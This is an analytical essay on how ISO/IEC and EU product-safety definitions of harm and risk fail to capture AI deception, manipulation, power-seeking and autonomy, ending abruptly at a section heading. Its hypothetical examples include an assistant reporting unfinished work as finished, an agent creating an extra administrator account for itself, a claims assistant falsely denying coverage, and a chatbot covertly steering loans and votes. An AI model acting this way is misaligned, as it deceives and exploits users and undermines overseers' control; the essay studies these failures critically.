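# Product-safety definitions in AI standards: what they miss about deception, manipulation and autonomy

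## What harm, hazard, risk and safety mean in product standards

Expert committees write product safety standards to set out how manufacturers should design, test and label their goods so that people do not get hurt. Many of the international standards come from ISO (the International Organization for Standardization), which works across most fields, and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission), which covers electrical and electronic equipment. Both also issue guides for the committees that write standards. The guide on safety is ISO/IEC Guide 51, now in its third edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014). It contains advice on putting safety into any kind of standard and, near the front, two pages of definitions. Committees for machinery, electronics and medical devices have used those definitions for decades, and AI committees have since adopted them. The difficulty is that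 AI systems can do things a press or an infusion pump cannot, such as mislead users or collect access that nobody meant to grant.

The international committee for AI standards is SC 42, a joint subcommittee of ISO and IEC that began work in 2018. Its European counterpart is JTC 21, which the regional bodies CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021. According to Becker, Junginger and colleagues (2021) in *AI at work*, JTC 21 adopts SC 42's standards as European ones and writes harmonised standards to support EU law on AI. Standards are not usually binding, but harmonised standards come close. Once the Official Journal of the EU carries a harmonised standard's reference, a manufacturer who applies the standard in full enjoys a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. For machinery alone, Becker and colleagues counted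 529 entries on the official list. The definitions in these standards therefore have legal weight. If a harmonised standard's definition of harm leaves out a kind of damage, a manufacturer can comply fully with the standard without ever checking for that damage.

### The chain of terms

Guide 51 defines sixteen terms, six of which build on one another. *Harm* covers damage to property or the environment as well as "injury or damage to the health of people". A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, and a *hazardous situation* is one in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard. *Risk* combines the probability that harm occurs with the severity of that harm. *Tolerable risk* is the level of risk that people accept "in a given context based on the current values of society", and the guide treats "acceptable risk" as a synonym. *Safety* is freedom from risk that is not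 tolerable.

The definitions of hazard, risk and safety all depend on the definition of harm. Written out in full, safety means freedom from any combination of likelihood and severity of injury, ill health, or damage to property or the environment that society would not accept. An effect that does not count as harm therefore does not make its source a hazard, does not add to risk, however often it happens, and cannot make a product unsafe.

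The guide's meaning of "safe" is also narrower than the everyday one. ISO/IEC acknowledge that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, whereas in the guide it means protected from *recognized* hazards that are likely to cause harm. The guide therefore advises drafters to avoid "safe" and "safety" as adjectives where they add nothing, and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", since buyers may read "safety" as a promise that nothing can go wrong.

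### A press with and without a guard

For example, the operator of a power press that stamps brackets out of sheet steel lays a blank between the dies by hand, withdraws the hand and starts the stroke. The moving ram is the hazard, and the operator is in a hazardous situation whenever they reach between the dies. If a worn clutch or a stray signal brings the ram down at that moment, the guide calls this a *hazardous event*, and the crushed hand is the harm.

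Probability, in Guide 51, depends on how much exposure to the hazard there is, on whether the hazardous event occurs, and on the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. The guide has no formula for combining these with severity. Multiplication is the simplest choice:

risk = exposures per year × chance of an unintended stroke per exposure × chance that the hand does not get clear × severity

The figures below are invented for illustration. Severity is measured in working days lost per injury. The guard is a gate with an interlock that stops the ram from moving while the gate is open. It fails on one loading in a thousand, because the interlock is faulty or the operator has tied the gate back to save time.

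| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Loadings per year with a hand under a ram that can move | 100,000 | 100 |
| Chance of an unintended stroke during one such loading | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Chance that the hand does not get clear | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Expected crushed hands per year | 0.08 (one in 12.5 years) | 0.00008 (one in 12,500 years) |
| Days lost per injury | 500 | 500 |
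| Risk, in expected days lost per year | 40 | 0.04 |

The guard cuts the risk by a factor of a thousand, entirely by reducing exposure. A hand that does get caught is crushed just as badly as before. Guards can also create new risks, which is why the guide has a clause about measures that reduce one risk and create another. Suppose the gate pinches a finger once in 100,000 closings, and each pinch leads to one lost day. That adds a full lost day per year, twenty-five times the remaining original risk, though few people would call the gate the main danger. Measuring harm in lost days is a choice to treat five hundred bruised fingers as equal to one ruined hand.

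Arithmetic cannot settle whether 0.04 days a year is tolerable. Guide 51 lists considerations to weigh rather than a threshold: the current values of society, the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, the demands on the product, and factors such as cost effectiveness. Committees also have to revisit their answer when new technology makes a further reduction in risk affordable. The first edition, ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for the inclusion of safety aspects in standards* (1990), was unusually explicit in separating the evaluation of a risk from the judgement of whether it is acceptable. It describes the first as "an empirical scientific activity", while the second depends on such things as the socio-economic and educational background of the society concerned. A press that still severs a hand once in 12,500 years can count as safe, even though a country with 12,500 such presses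 would have one severed hand a year on average.

Guide 51 gives first priority to inherently safe design, then to guards and protective devices, and then to information for users. For the press, inherently safe design might mean dies that open too narrowly to admit a finger, and information would be a warning plate and a manual. Design comes first because experience shows that even good guards "can fail or be violated" and that users may ignore instructions. The operator who ties back the gate is a case of *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which Guide 51 defines as use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". Designers have to plan for this misuse as well as for the use described in the manual.

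### The missing word "physical"

The definition of harm has changed twice. In 1990 it was "Physical injury and/or damage to health or property". The second edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (1999), added the environment and kept "physical injury". The 2014 text changed "physical injury" to "injury".

It is unclear why the joint working group removed the adjective. The foreword to the 2014 edition lists eight main changes, including a switch from "harmful event" to "hazardous event", but does not list the change to the definition of harm. The closest item is an update of terms "used in the context of consumer safety". ANSI's *ISO and IEC Publish Revised Guidance Document Covering the Inclusion of Safety* (2014), the announcement by the American member of ISO, mentions updated terminology and a greater focus on children, elderly people and people with disabilities, but does not explain the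 removal either. The group may have meant to include psychological injury, or it may have thought the word was redundant.

The effect of deleting "physical" depends on how one reads the 1999 phrase "physical injury or damage to the health of people". If "physical" applied only to "injury", damage to mental health already counted as harm, and the revision changed little. If it applied to both nouns, the revision extended the definition to non-physical damage to health. The 1999 edition's note on hazards gives mainly bodily examples, listing electric shock, crushing, cutting, toxic, fire and drowning hazards. The 2014 edition has no such note. A column in Outsourced Pharma (2021) called the same change in ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, "subtle, but very important", because harm was no longer limited to physical injury. This suggests that at least some practitioners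 think the change matters, but it is not evidence of what the committee intended. Even on the broader reading, a person has to end up injured or in worse health, so a false belief alone does not count as harm.

Electropedia's *harm* (2013), an entry in IEC's online vocabulary, still uses the old wording "physical injury", with the 1999 guide as its source. Another Electropedia entry, taken from a 2010 IEC guide on low-voltage equipment, has "physical injury or damage to persons, property, and livestock". Readers who look up "harm" in standards can therefore find several definitions, and need to check whose definition they are reading.

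ISO/IEC began a periodic review of its guide *Safety aspects* (2014) on 15 October 2024 and confirmed it unchanged on 14 July 2025, so no new edition is on the way. In February 2026, IEC's *Guidelines for safety-related risk assessment and risk reduction for collaborative safety system* (2026), a new guide for workspaces shared by people and machines, still listed the 2014 text as a normative reference, a document that readers need in order to apply the new one. The new guide's introduction names machine learning and autonomy among the technologies that standards writers should now consider, but its goal is still tolerable risk for people, property and the environment. IEC's management board has decided that such guides may contain mandatory requirements, marked by the word "shall", which IEC committees working within a guide's scope have to follow.

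### Functional safety and IEC 61508

The press calculation rests on the unstated assumption that interlock faults and unintended strokes of the ram are independent. If one unintended stroke in a hundred instead comes from a controller fault that also disables the interlock, the gate gives no protection during those strokes, and all 100,000 loadings count as exposures again. The expected number of crushed hands then rises from 0.00008 to about 0.00088 a year, eleven times the figure in the table, even though neither part has become less reliable on its own.

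Engineers treat such problems as matters of *functional safety*, the part of overall safety that depends on safety-related control systems and other risk-reduction measures working correctly. The basic standard is IEC 61508, which covers electrical, electronic and programmable electronic systems. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report by SC 42 on functional safety and AI, includes its definitions. The machine is the *equipment under control*. A *safety function*, such as the interlock on the gate, is meant to achieve or maintain a safe state of that equipment with respect to a specific hazardous event. A sharp edge on the press frame is a matter of safety but not of functional safety, because no control system is involved.

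IEC 61508 also defines a *systematic failure*, which has a definite cause that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the documentation can remove. Software faults are of this kind. A factory can fix a worn-out relay by fitting a new one, but if a programmer wrote the interlock logic wrongly, every press with that program has the fault, and replacing the controller with an identical one doesn't remove it.

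According to Becker and colleagues, the standard covers a system from design to decommissioning and sorts safety functions by the level of integrity they require. It was not a harmonised European standard when they wrote, but engineers often used it as a reference where no harmonised standard applied. ISO 12100, the general standard on machine safety, also refers to it on software, so it is the natural reference for engineers when a product contains AI. Its 2010 definition of harm still includes the word "physical".

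### A second meaning of "risk"

ISO has another definition of risk, which comes from management rather than engineering. ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect is any deviation from what was expected, and it can be positive, negative or both. The definition does not include harm or a victim.

For the owner of the press, organisational risk includes the price of steel, a strike, and a new customer who doubles the orders. In the product sense, the guard removes nearly all the risk of a crushed hand. That also reduces organisational risk if the owner counts injuries among the things to avoid, but the guard adds to organisational risk by slowing the line and putting the month's output in doubt.

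SC 42's report on functional safety contains both definitions, labelled "functional safety risk" and "organizational risk". In a note, ISO/IEC call the ISO 31000 version the core definition and explain that the report needs a more specific one because its risks concern harm. The definitions also differ over whose interests count, so product risk is not strictly a special case of organisational risk. Product risk is limited to harm but includes harm to anyone, such as a visitor who gets too close to the press, whereas organisational risk includes any kind of loss, but only to the extent that it affects the organisation's objectives.

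Under the ISO 31000 definition of risk, a company that lists honesty towards customers among its objectives can enter "the assistant misleads people" in its risk register without showing that anyone was harmed. The same definition would let a company that aims to increase the hours people spend with its product record successful manipulation as a favourable deviation.

### The failures that test the vocabulary

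Deception, manipulation, power-seeking and autonomy are not among Guide 51's sixteen terms. Writers on AI use all four loosely, so each needs a working definition. Each also raises a problem for a different part of the chain.

*Manipulation* is influence on a person's beliefs or choices that bypasses or subverts their reasoning. Suppose a shopping assistant learns to offer a customer an expensive subscription late at night, when she is tired and tends to agree. She is not injured, and nothing she owns is broken. She has less money, but she agreed to spend it, so it is doubtful that this counts as "damage to property". She has lost a decision that was properly hers. Without injury or damage, there is no harm in Guide 51's sense, and so no hazard or risk, even if the assistant does the same to a million people. The guide's terms do cover manipulation that leads to injury through debt, distress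 or self-harm, and a defender of the guide could argue that serious manipulation always does so eventually. But the terms leave out manipulation that has no such consequences.

*Deception* is behaviour by an AI system that systematically produces false beliefs in others and serves some goal or reward of the system. The system need not intend anything or be conscious. For example, an assistant trained on users' ratings may come to report unfinished work as finished because users rate such reports more highly. This assistant may not be broken. Every component runs as its makers built it, and an engineer looking for a fault like a worn clutch will find none. It is reasonable to say that the fault lies in the training, which makes it a systematic failure in the sense of IEC 61508. But calling something a failure requires a statement of what the system should have done, and for AI there may not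 be one. ISO/IEC list the "non-existence of an a priori specification" among the problems of verifying such systems.

Deception also undermines the last of the guide's three ways to reduce risk, which is information for users. The 1999 edition states the premise of this method, that users have a role to play by complying with the information that the designer or supplier provides. The text of a warning plate on a press does not change to suit the operator, but a product that supplies the information itself can give users false information, and a user who complies with it may be worse off than one who ignores it.

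*Power-seeking* means acquiring access, resources or influence beyond what the task was meant to require. A small example is a software agent that is given an administrator's password to fix one fault and creates a second account for itself in case the first is closed. The extreme case is *loss of control*, a state in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop the system. The definition of hazard is broad enough to cover both, since anything can be a potential source of harm. The account of how harm comes about fits less well. In the press example, the interlock failed through wear, bad design or an impatient operator, and not through anything the press did. A power-seeking system may itself take the actions that lead to harm, including interfering with the guard.

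Engineers have a vocabulary for opponents, but it belongs to security. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全*, a paper on why Chinese needs separate words for "safety" and "security", distinguishes the two by the direction of harm. Safety concerns harm that the system does to its surroundings through failures, limited performance or foreseeable misuse. Security concerns harm to the system from threats in its surroundings, and its analysts expect an attacker who has a will and goals and who learns. Zhao adds that the two interact, as when an attack on a train's software disables its brakes. An AI system that works around its operators' controls fits neither category well, because the harm is to its surroundings, as in safety, but its behaviour resembles an attacker's. The closest existing category is probably the insider, which Zhao lists among the sources of security risk, but an insider is ordinarily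 a person.

The phrase "autonomy harms" covers two senses of *autonomy*. Personal autonomy is a person's capacity to form and act on their own decisions. System autonomy is the degree to which an AI system acts, or sets its goals, without human intervention. The customer with the unwanted subscription lost some personal autonomy. The agent with the second account had too much system autonomy, which can happen without impairing anyone's personal autonomy. Both problems can occur in one product, as when an assistant with wide permissions cancels its owner's appointments because it has inferred that she should rest.

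The definition of harm is again the obstacle to covering personal autonomy, while for system autonomy the obstacle is the definitions of use. Guide 51 defines intended use as use that follows the supplier's information or common practice, and reasonably foreseeable misuse as misuse that results from predictable human behaviour. Both definitions describe things people do with a product, so neither covers the assistant cancelling the appointments when its owner has done nothing with it.

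## How the product definitions entered AI standards

Standards committees usually copy their definition of harm from an older standard. Under the definition, they put a source note in square brackets with that standard's number and year. If they have changed the text, they add "modified" and briefly describe the change. Readers can follow these notes back to find out where a definition came from and how old it is.

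### From machine safety into TR 5469

SC 42's report on functional safety, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is the clearest example. Engineers know it as TR 5469. It is a technical report, so it gives information and sets no requirements. Its definition of *harm* begins "physical injury or damage to the health of people" and cites the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, Part 4, which holds the definitions for that series. That part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), uses the same words and cites the 1999 edition of Guide 51. The definition of *hazard* also came from Guide 51 by way of IEC 61508.

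An AI document published in 2024 therefore defines harm in words from 1999, although Guide 51 dropped "physical" from its definition in 2014. The 1999 edition was still current when IEC used it in 2010. But IEC cites the guide by year, and for dated references only the cited edition applies, so the 2014 revision did not change IEC 61508 or anything that other committees copied from it. Some committees did adopt the newer wording. ISO 17776, a 2016 standard on major accidents at offshore oil and gas installations, defines harm without "physical", according to the drilling industry's IADC lexicon.

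SC 42 credits its entry for *safety* to IEC 61508 as well and mentions no change, but the wording differs from IEC's and matches that of the 2014 guide.

| | Guide 51 (1999) | IEC 61508-4 (2010) | Guide 51 (2014) | TR 5469 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to people | physical injury or damage to health | physical injury or damage to health | injury or damage to health | physical injury or damage to health |
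| Safety | freedom from unacceptable risk | freedom from unacceptable risk | freedom from risk which is not tolerable | freedom from risk which is not tolerable |

The two wordings of safety mean nearly the same thing, since Guide 51 treats "acceptable" and "tolerable" risk as synonyms. The mismatch suggests that someone on the committee had a copy of the 2014 guide or a document based on it. It is unclear whether the drafters chose to keep "physical" or overlooked it.

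In TR 5469, SC 42 also left out a note that IEC attaches to *hazard*, again without recording the change. IEC explains in the note that the term includes dangers with a long-term effect on a person's health, such as the release of a toxic substance, as well as sudden ones like fire and explosion. The note would help anyone arguing that months of distress caused by a manipulative chatbot count as harm.

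SC 42 also took the report's two definitions of *risk* from different standards, the product definition from IEC 61508 and the organisational one from ISO 31000. It marked both as modified because it had to add a label to each to tell them apart. Engineers who build safety functions use the product definition and SC 42's other documents on risk use the organisational one, so a report that connects the two groups could hardly omit either.

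National standards bodies have since reissued the text. A catalogue entry for the ISO/IEC report lists identical Danish, Australian and German editions, and the Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) adopted the report unchanged.

### From ISO 31000 into ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001

SC 42's main guidance on managing AI risk is ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023. It has no definitions of its own and uses the terms in ISO 31000, in ISO's risk management vocabulary and in ISO/IEC 22989 (SC 42's AI vocabulary). It therefore takes the organisational meaning of "risk" from ISO 31000.

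CEN-CENELEC's *Information technology* (2024), the European edition, has the same text as the international one. It takes more than vocabulary from ISO 31000, following it clause by clause and adding advice where AI seems to call for it. For the first three principles of risk management, it gives only the note "No specific guidance beyond ISO 31000:2018". It describes the purpose of risk management as "the creation and protection of value". It asks organisations to consider a system's impact on stakeholders and to talk with external groups about harms as well as benefits, but it treats people outside the organisation as parties whose interests the organisation should take into account while pursuing its own objectives.

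ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and procedures by which an organisation runs its AI work. It also uses the organisational meaning of risk. It requires organisations to assess what their AI systems could do to individuals and societies, but as a separate exercise that feeds into the risk assessment.

An invented example illustrates the gap between risk to an organisation and risk to a person. Suppose a travel insurer has trained an AI assistant that answers questions about claims to close conversations quickly. The assistant learns that people tend to leave when it tells them that their policy does not cover the loss. Each year it falsely tells 10,000 customers this, and each gives up a claim worth €300, for a total loss of €3 million. One in 500 finds out and complains, and each complaint costs the insurer €2,000, so the insurer's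 expected cost is €40,000 a year.

Then a new version of the assistant gives more convincing explanations for its false answers, and only one customer in 5,000 finds out. The insurer's expected cost falls to €4,000, while customers lose about as much as before. A careful risk manager would add the chance of a scandal or a fine, which could be far more expensive than the complaints, but that chance also shrinks when fewer people notice. For most defects, harm to customers and cost to the company rise together, so the organisational measure is a tolerable substitute for the personal one, but with deception, harm and cost can move in opposite directions.

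The product definition also misses this case. As with the unwanted subscription, there is no injury and probably no damage to property, so the assistant poses almost no risk under the definitions in TR 5469.

### The Joint Research Centre's objection

The difference became a practical problem when the EU needed standards for the AI Act, its general law on AI, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act sets detailed requirements for *high-risk* systems, such as those for recruitment or medical devices, and providers can show compliance by following harmonised standards. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, examined whether the international standards could serve this purpose.

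Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan*, found that the international standards under consideration already covered part of what the AI Act required, and that European committees planned to address many of the remaining gaps. Soler Garrido was more critical a year later in an analysis of ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001, which appears in Evas's slides for a Commission webinar, *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024). The analysis lists the standards' "risk definition" among the points of misalignment, along with their focus on organisations over products, their emphasis on guidance over requirements, and gaps in their technical coverage.

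The JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a policy brief from later in 2024, gives the fullest statement, though it stresses that the views are its authors' own. It describes "fundamental differences" between international standards, which tend to protect the objectives of organisations using AI, and the Act, which is meant to protect the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. It concludes that the objectives and approach of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the Act's, though some of the standard's clauses are usable.

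Only part of this objection is about definitions. ISO/IEC 23894 makes recommendations but sets no requirements, so it could not give a presumption of conformity even if it used the product definition of risk. ISO/IEC 42001 does set requirements, so it is the better test of the JRC's point about whose interests count.

SC 42's members do not seem to have replied to the JRC's analysis in print. The closest thing to an answer is an earlier note in ISO/IEC 23894. It acknowledges that standards have "significantly different definitions" of risk, that some cover only negative outcomes, "for example, safety-related concerns", and that the difference often causes confusion. ISO/IEC 23894 still keeps the ISO 31000 meaning. In its defence, it was written for organisations of every kind around the world, more than a year before the EU settled the text of the Act. It also allows a company to count its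 customers' safety among its objectives, but does not require it to.

JTC 21, the European committee, declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO/IEC, citing "the specificities of the European context", according to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2024). A proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, had called for comparing ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001 with the Act's article on risk management and writing a European standard to fill the gaps. The resulting draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*, expressly excludes the management of risk faced by organisations.

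Meanwhile, CEN had approved ISO/IEC 23894 unchanged as a European standard in February 2024, and CEN's rules oblige its members in 34 countries to adopt it nationally. It is not a *harmonised* standard, and following it gives no presumption of conformity. But Europe now has one official standard on AI risk that uses the organisational meaning of "risk" and is drafting another that excludes that meaning.

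### Into the AI Act

The EU's legislators took the AI Act's definition of risk from product safety. Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. Evas, a Commission official, points out that this is in line with Guide 51 and with the rest of the New Legislative Framework, the common model for 26 EU acts on products such as machinery, toys and medical devices. Evas contrasts it with definitions based on uncertainty.

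The legislators also copied Guide 51's order of priorities. Under Article 9, providers of high-risk systems must first remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control those they cannot eliminate, and then inform and, where appropriate, train the organisations that deploy the system. Evas labels these steps "safety by design", "protective measures" and "information for safety", terms familiar to machinery engineers.

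The legislators did not copy the definition of harm, so the Act defines risk in terms of harm but leaves harm undefined. Evas notes this in a set of slides and supplies a definition from general product legislation, "injury or damage". The legislators describe harm much more broadly in Recital 5 of the Act, where they write that AI can cause material or immaterial harm, "including physical, psychological, societal or economic harm".

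Which of these a provider uses makes a large difference. The travel insurer's customers have suffered economic harm under Recital 5, and the full €3 million would count. Recitals explain why legislators passed a law and help courts interpret it, but they create no duties of their own. The duty to manage risk is in Article 9, which covers known and reasonably foreseeable risks "to health, safety or fundamental rights". An assistant for travel claims would probably not be a high-risk system. Even if it were, somebody would have to show that wrongly refusing someone €300 affects a fundamental right.

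Fundamental rights are new to product-safety law. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) treats the extension from health and safety to rights as one of two main sources of uncertainty in how authorities will apply the Act. A Commission presentation by André, in *Standardisation work in support of AI Act*, describes the Act as product safety legislation plus a "fundamental rights' layer". The definition of risk belongs to the product-safety part, and standards writers have to work out how it applies to fundamental rights. Evas lists some risks that fall between the two parts, including automation bias, the tendency of users to rely too heavily on a system's output. Automation bias harms users' judgement first, and the Act deals with it under human oversight.

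The harmonised standards that should settle these questions are late. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* that the deadline has passed without publication of the full list, and that the terms in the drafts are not necessarily consistent with the Act. They used ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001, among others, to define terms in a machine-readable vocabulary for documenting AI risks. They call these standards strong contenders for harmonisation, which is hard to reconcile with the JRC's assessment. Using their definitions also brings the organisational vocabulary into tools for complying with a law that defines risk differently.

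### Why committees reuse old definitions

The official reason is consistency. In the introduction to its definitions, IEC expects that shared principles and terminology across industries will bring "both safety and economic benefits". IEC 61508 is also a *basic safety publication*, and technical committees are responsible for using such publications wherever they apply.

If the factory replaced the gate on the power press with a camera and a neural network that stops the ram when it detects a hand, the network, the relay and the brake would serve one safety function. An engineer checks whether such a function is reliable enough by combining the probabilities of a dangerous failure in each part, which works only if "dangerous" means the same thing for every part. If the AI standard also counted the stress of working under a camera all day, its figures could no longer be combined with those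 for the brake.

Certification also creates a commercial reason to keep the existing definition of harm. The consultancy Gofore (2025) describes how manufacturers develop components to IEC 61508, have them assessed by inspection companies such as the German TÜVs, and sell these "compliant items" to several industries. A new definition would raise doubts about what the existing assessments still cover.

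The committees that write these standards also overlap. The successor to TR 5469 comes from a joint working group of SC 42 and SC 65A, the IEC subcommittee responsible for IEC 61508, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, so the people who maintain the old definitions are helping to write the new document. Europe has similar links to the international committees. A presentation by Danish Standards lists Kim Skov Hilding, who is also a convenor in SC 42, as secretary of JTC 21, and summarises the Vienna Agreement between ISO and CEN as an "international first principle". These overlaps save the committees a lot of duplicate work, but they also make it less likely that members will question a familiar definition.

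The case for reusing the product definitions is strong for the purpose SC 42 gives TR 5469. The report is for developers who want to put AI inside safety functions, use conventional safety functions to guard AI-controlled equipment, or design safety functions with the help of AI. A network that detects hands is not used to persuade customers, and "physical injury" describes the harm it is there to prevent. The case is weaker for other products. The report's introduction lists financial data, social networking and digital assistants among the successful applications of machine learning, and most of what can go wrong with those causes no physical injury.

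*Risk, Harm and Damage as Preset Rational Categories in AI Literature* (Cocito, Marquenie and De Hert, 2024) argues that people who begin an inquiry with fixed categories tend to overlook whatever does not fit. The paper borrows from the philosopher John Dewey the idea that an inquiry starts with a sense that something is wrong, before anyone can name it. For example, a regulator might receive complaints about strange hiring patterns long before anybody identifies a biased algorithm. The paper criticizes EU data protection law and the AI Act, but its argument applies at least as well to a committee that defines harm by copying an entry from 1999. It is less helpful on what to do next, since a test laboratory cannot certify a product without a written definition. The argument does support looking at how AI systems actually go wrong before choosing that definition.

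### IEC 61508 opens up to AI

For a long time the narrow definition of harm mattered little in functional safety, because IEC 61508 discouraged engineers from using AI in the more demanding safety functions. The standard sorts safety functions into four *safety integrity levels*, and functions at higher levels must fail less often. The lowest failure rate that IEC allows as a target for a single system in continuous operation is one dangerous failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

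Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability*, report that Part 3 of the standard, on software, advises against AI from level 2 upwards. AI may make it harder to show that software meets its specification, contains no design faults, and is understandable, predictable and testable. They add that standards for railways, the process industry and machinery adopted the same position, while ISO 26262, for cars, does not mention AI.

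Sovrano and Masetti describe the result as a practical ban, which is somewhat too strong. The table entry concerns AI used to correct faults, and developers can still use a technique marked "not recommended" if they can justify the choice to an assessor. Sovrano and Masetti also predicted that Europe would either harmonise IEC 61508 or replace it by 2024. Neither had happened by late 2025, when Gofore still described the standard as not harmonised under any EU directive.

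A third edition is expected in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. Voting on Part 1 ended on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and IEC registered the final text of Part 3 in June.

The new edition brings AI into scope through three classes that TR 5469 introduced. Developers can build and check class I technology with existing safety standards. Those standards are not enough for class II, but other known methods can make up the difference. No known set of methods is sufficient for class III. BSI's draft of Part 1, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, applies the standard as it stands to class I software, and to class II only together with a further document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It is less clear whether the standard covers class III, because the draft of Part 1 does not include it, whereas BSI's draft of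 Part 3 names all three classes in a sentence that is hard to parse.

TS 22440 is the joint working group's successor to TR 5469. As a technical specification, it can contain requirements, which a technical report cannot. ISO/IEC first planned a single document, but in May 2024 they closed that project and registered a Part 1 for requirements, with guidance and worked examples to follow in Parts 2 and 3. Comments on the ISO/IEC committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, so the examples were still at an early stage of approval then. If IEC publishes first, its provisions on class II will depend on an unfinished specification.

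It is unclear whether IEC will keep "physical injury" in its definition of harm. The foreword to the 2025 draft of Part 4 (IEC, 2025) lists new definitions for the AI classes and several other subjects. It does not mention harm, though the "various clarifications" it refers to could include it. If IEC adopts the 2014 wording, TR 5469 will still have the old wording until SC 42 revises or replaces the report, because its source note cites the 2010 edition.

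## Manipulation and the definition of harm

Imagine a free budgeting chatbot with 10 million users in one EU country. Its operator has given it two instructions that users cannot see. The first is to steer users who are short of money towards instalment loans from a partner bank. The second is to argue against a proposed legal cap on interest rates whenever it gets the chance. The country will soon hold a referendum on the cap.

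A warehouse worker who is behind on his rent takes three of the loans and cannot repay them. After months of bad sleep, he sees a doctor, who diagnoses depression. A teacher borrows through the chatbot to buy a used car, although her bank would have lent her the same sum for €400 less. A retired bus driver borrows nothing, but after weeks of passing remarks that caps cut poor families off from credit, he opposes the cap he used to support.

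The chatbot manipulated all three, because it hid a motive that each would have wanted to consider. Whether it harmed them depends on the definition of harm.

| | IEC 61508 (2010) | Guide 51 (2014) | AI Act, Recital 5 | AI Act, Article 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker: depression | On one reading | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Teacher: €400 | No | Probably not | Yes | Probably not |
| Driver: changed opinion | No | No | Unclear | Very unlikely |

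### What counts under each wording

SC 42 copied the definition of harm from IEC 61508 into TR 5469, so it is a fair example of the definitions AI engineers are given, even though IEC 61508 deals with control systems and nobody would certify a budgeting chatbot to it. The definition includes "physical injury or damage to the health of people". The worker's depression counts as harm if "physical" describes only "injury". If it also describes "damage to the health of people", only bodily effects such as lost sleep would count.

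He does not have this problem under the 2014 wording of Guide 51. ISO/IEC add in a note on scope that safety can include long-term health consequences, so it does not matter that his illness took months to develop. He may also be a "vulnerable consumer", which the guide defines as someone at greater risk of harm because of age, literacy, physical or mental condition, or lack of access to safety information. Because this definition also depends on "harm", someone who is merely easy to persuade does not qualify.

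Like the customer with the unwanted subscription, the teacher has lost only money, and it is doubtful that this counts as "damage to property". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which cover the AI Act, add to the doubt. They group "material damage to property" with bodily injury under physical harm and put financial loss under a separate heading. Apart from damage to the environment, Guide 51's whole definition of harm is close to the Commission's category of physical harm, which is only one of several types.

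The driver is healthy and has lost no money. Recital 5 of the AI Act mentions "societal" harm, which might cover a large number of people like him but does not seem to cover one person. He would not count as harmed under either product definition even if the chatbot had changed his mind by flashing hidden images at him.

### Psychological injury and the Character.AI lawsuits

The best-known lawsuits over injuries linked to chatbots concern Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the service's maker, Character Technologies, in federal court in Florida over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She alleged that the company had designed the characters in a way that drew children into emotional dependence and had failed to warn of the danger. Other families, including the parents of a 13-year-old girl in Colorado, brought similar cases.

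A death is harm under every edition of Guide 51, whether or not the definition includes the word "physical". It is harder to trace how a product leads to injury through what a child comes to believe and feel. The guide's rules on reasonably foreseeable misuse allow for injuries that happen this way, and ISO/IEC tell drafters to give special consideration to children and other consumers who are often unable to understand the risks. A design team that took this guidance seriously would have had to ask what happens when a lonely teenager treats a character as a partner.

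In May 2025 the judge in Garcia's case allowed her product liability claims to go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about ideas expressed in it. A missing age check is clearly a matter of design. A sentence that talks a user into something is harder to classify, and manipulation consists largely of such sentences. Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others, so those cases ended without a ruling on whether the chatbots had caused the deaths.

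For less extreme injuries, the argument depends on how "health" is defined. European product law now explicitly includes mental health. The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, refers in a recital to the World Health Organization's definition of health as complete physical, mental and social well-being. The same recital lists depression and loss of sleep among the risks that new technologies may pose. According to the European Commission, the regulation serves as a safety net for consumer products that more specific safety laws don't cover, and the risks it addresses include those to mental health.

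The Product Liability Directive of 2024 goes further in one respect, because it gives injured people a right to compensation. It treats software as a product and counts "medically recognised damage to psychological health" as personal injury. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. If European legislators understand health in this way, "damage to the health of people" already covers the worker's depression, and arguably did in 1999, so a committee needs no new definition for it.

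This argument seems right for the worker, but Guide 51 is used worldwide, and European legislators cannot settle what its words mean elsewhere. The phrase "medically recognised" also leaves out the months of worry before the diagnosis. The directive's recitals exclude pure economic loss, so the teacher could not claim her €400 under it. The driver isn't ill, and even the World Health Organization's very broad definition of health does not help him, since he may feel content with his new opinion.

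### How far chatbots can move opinions

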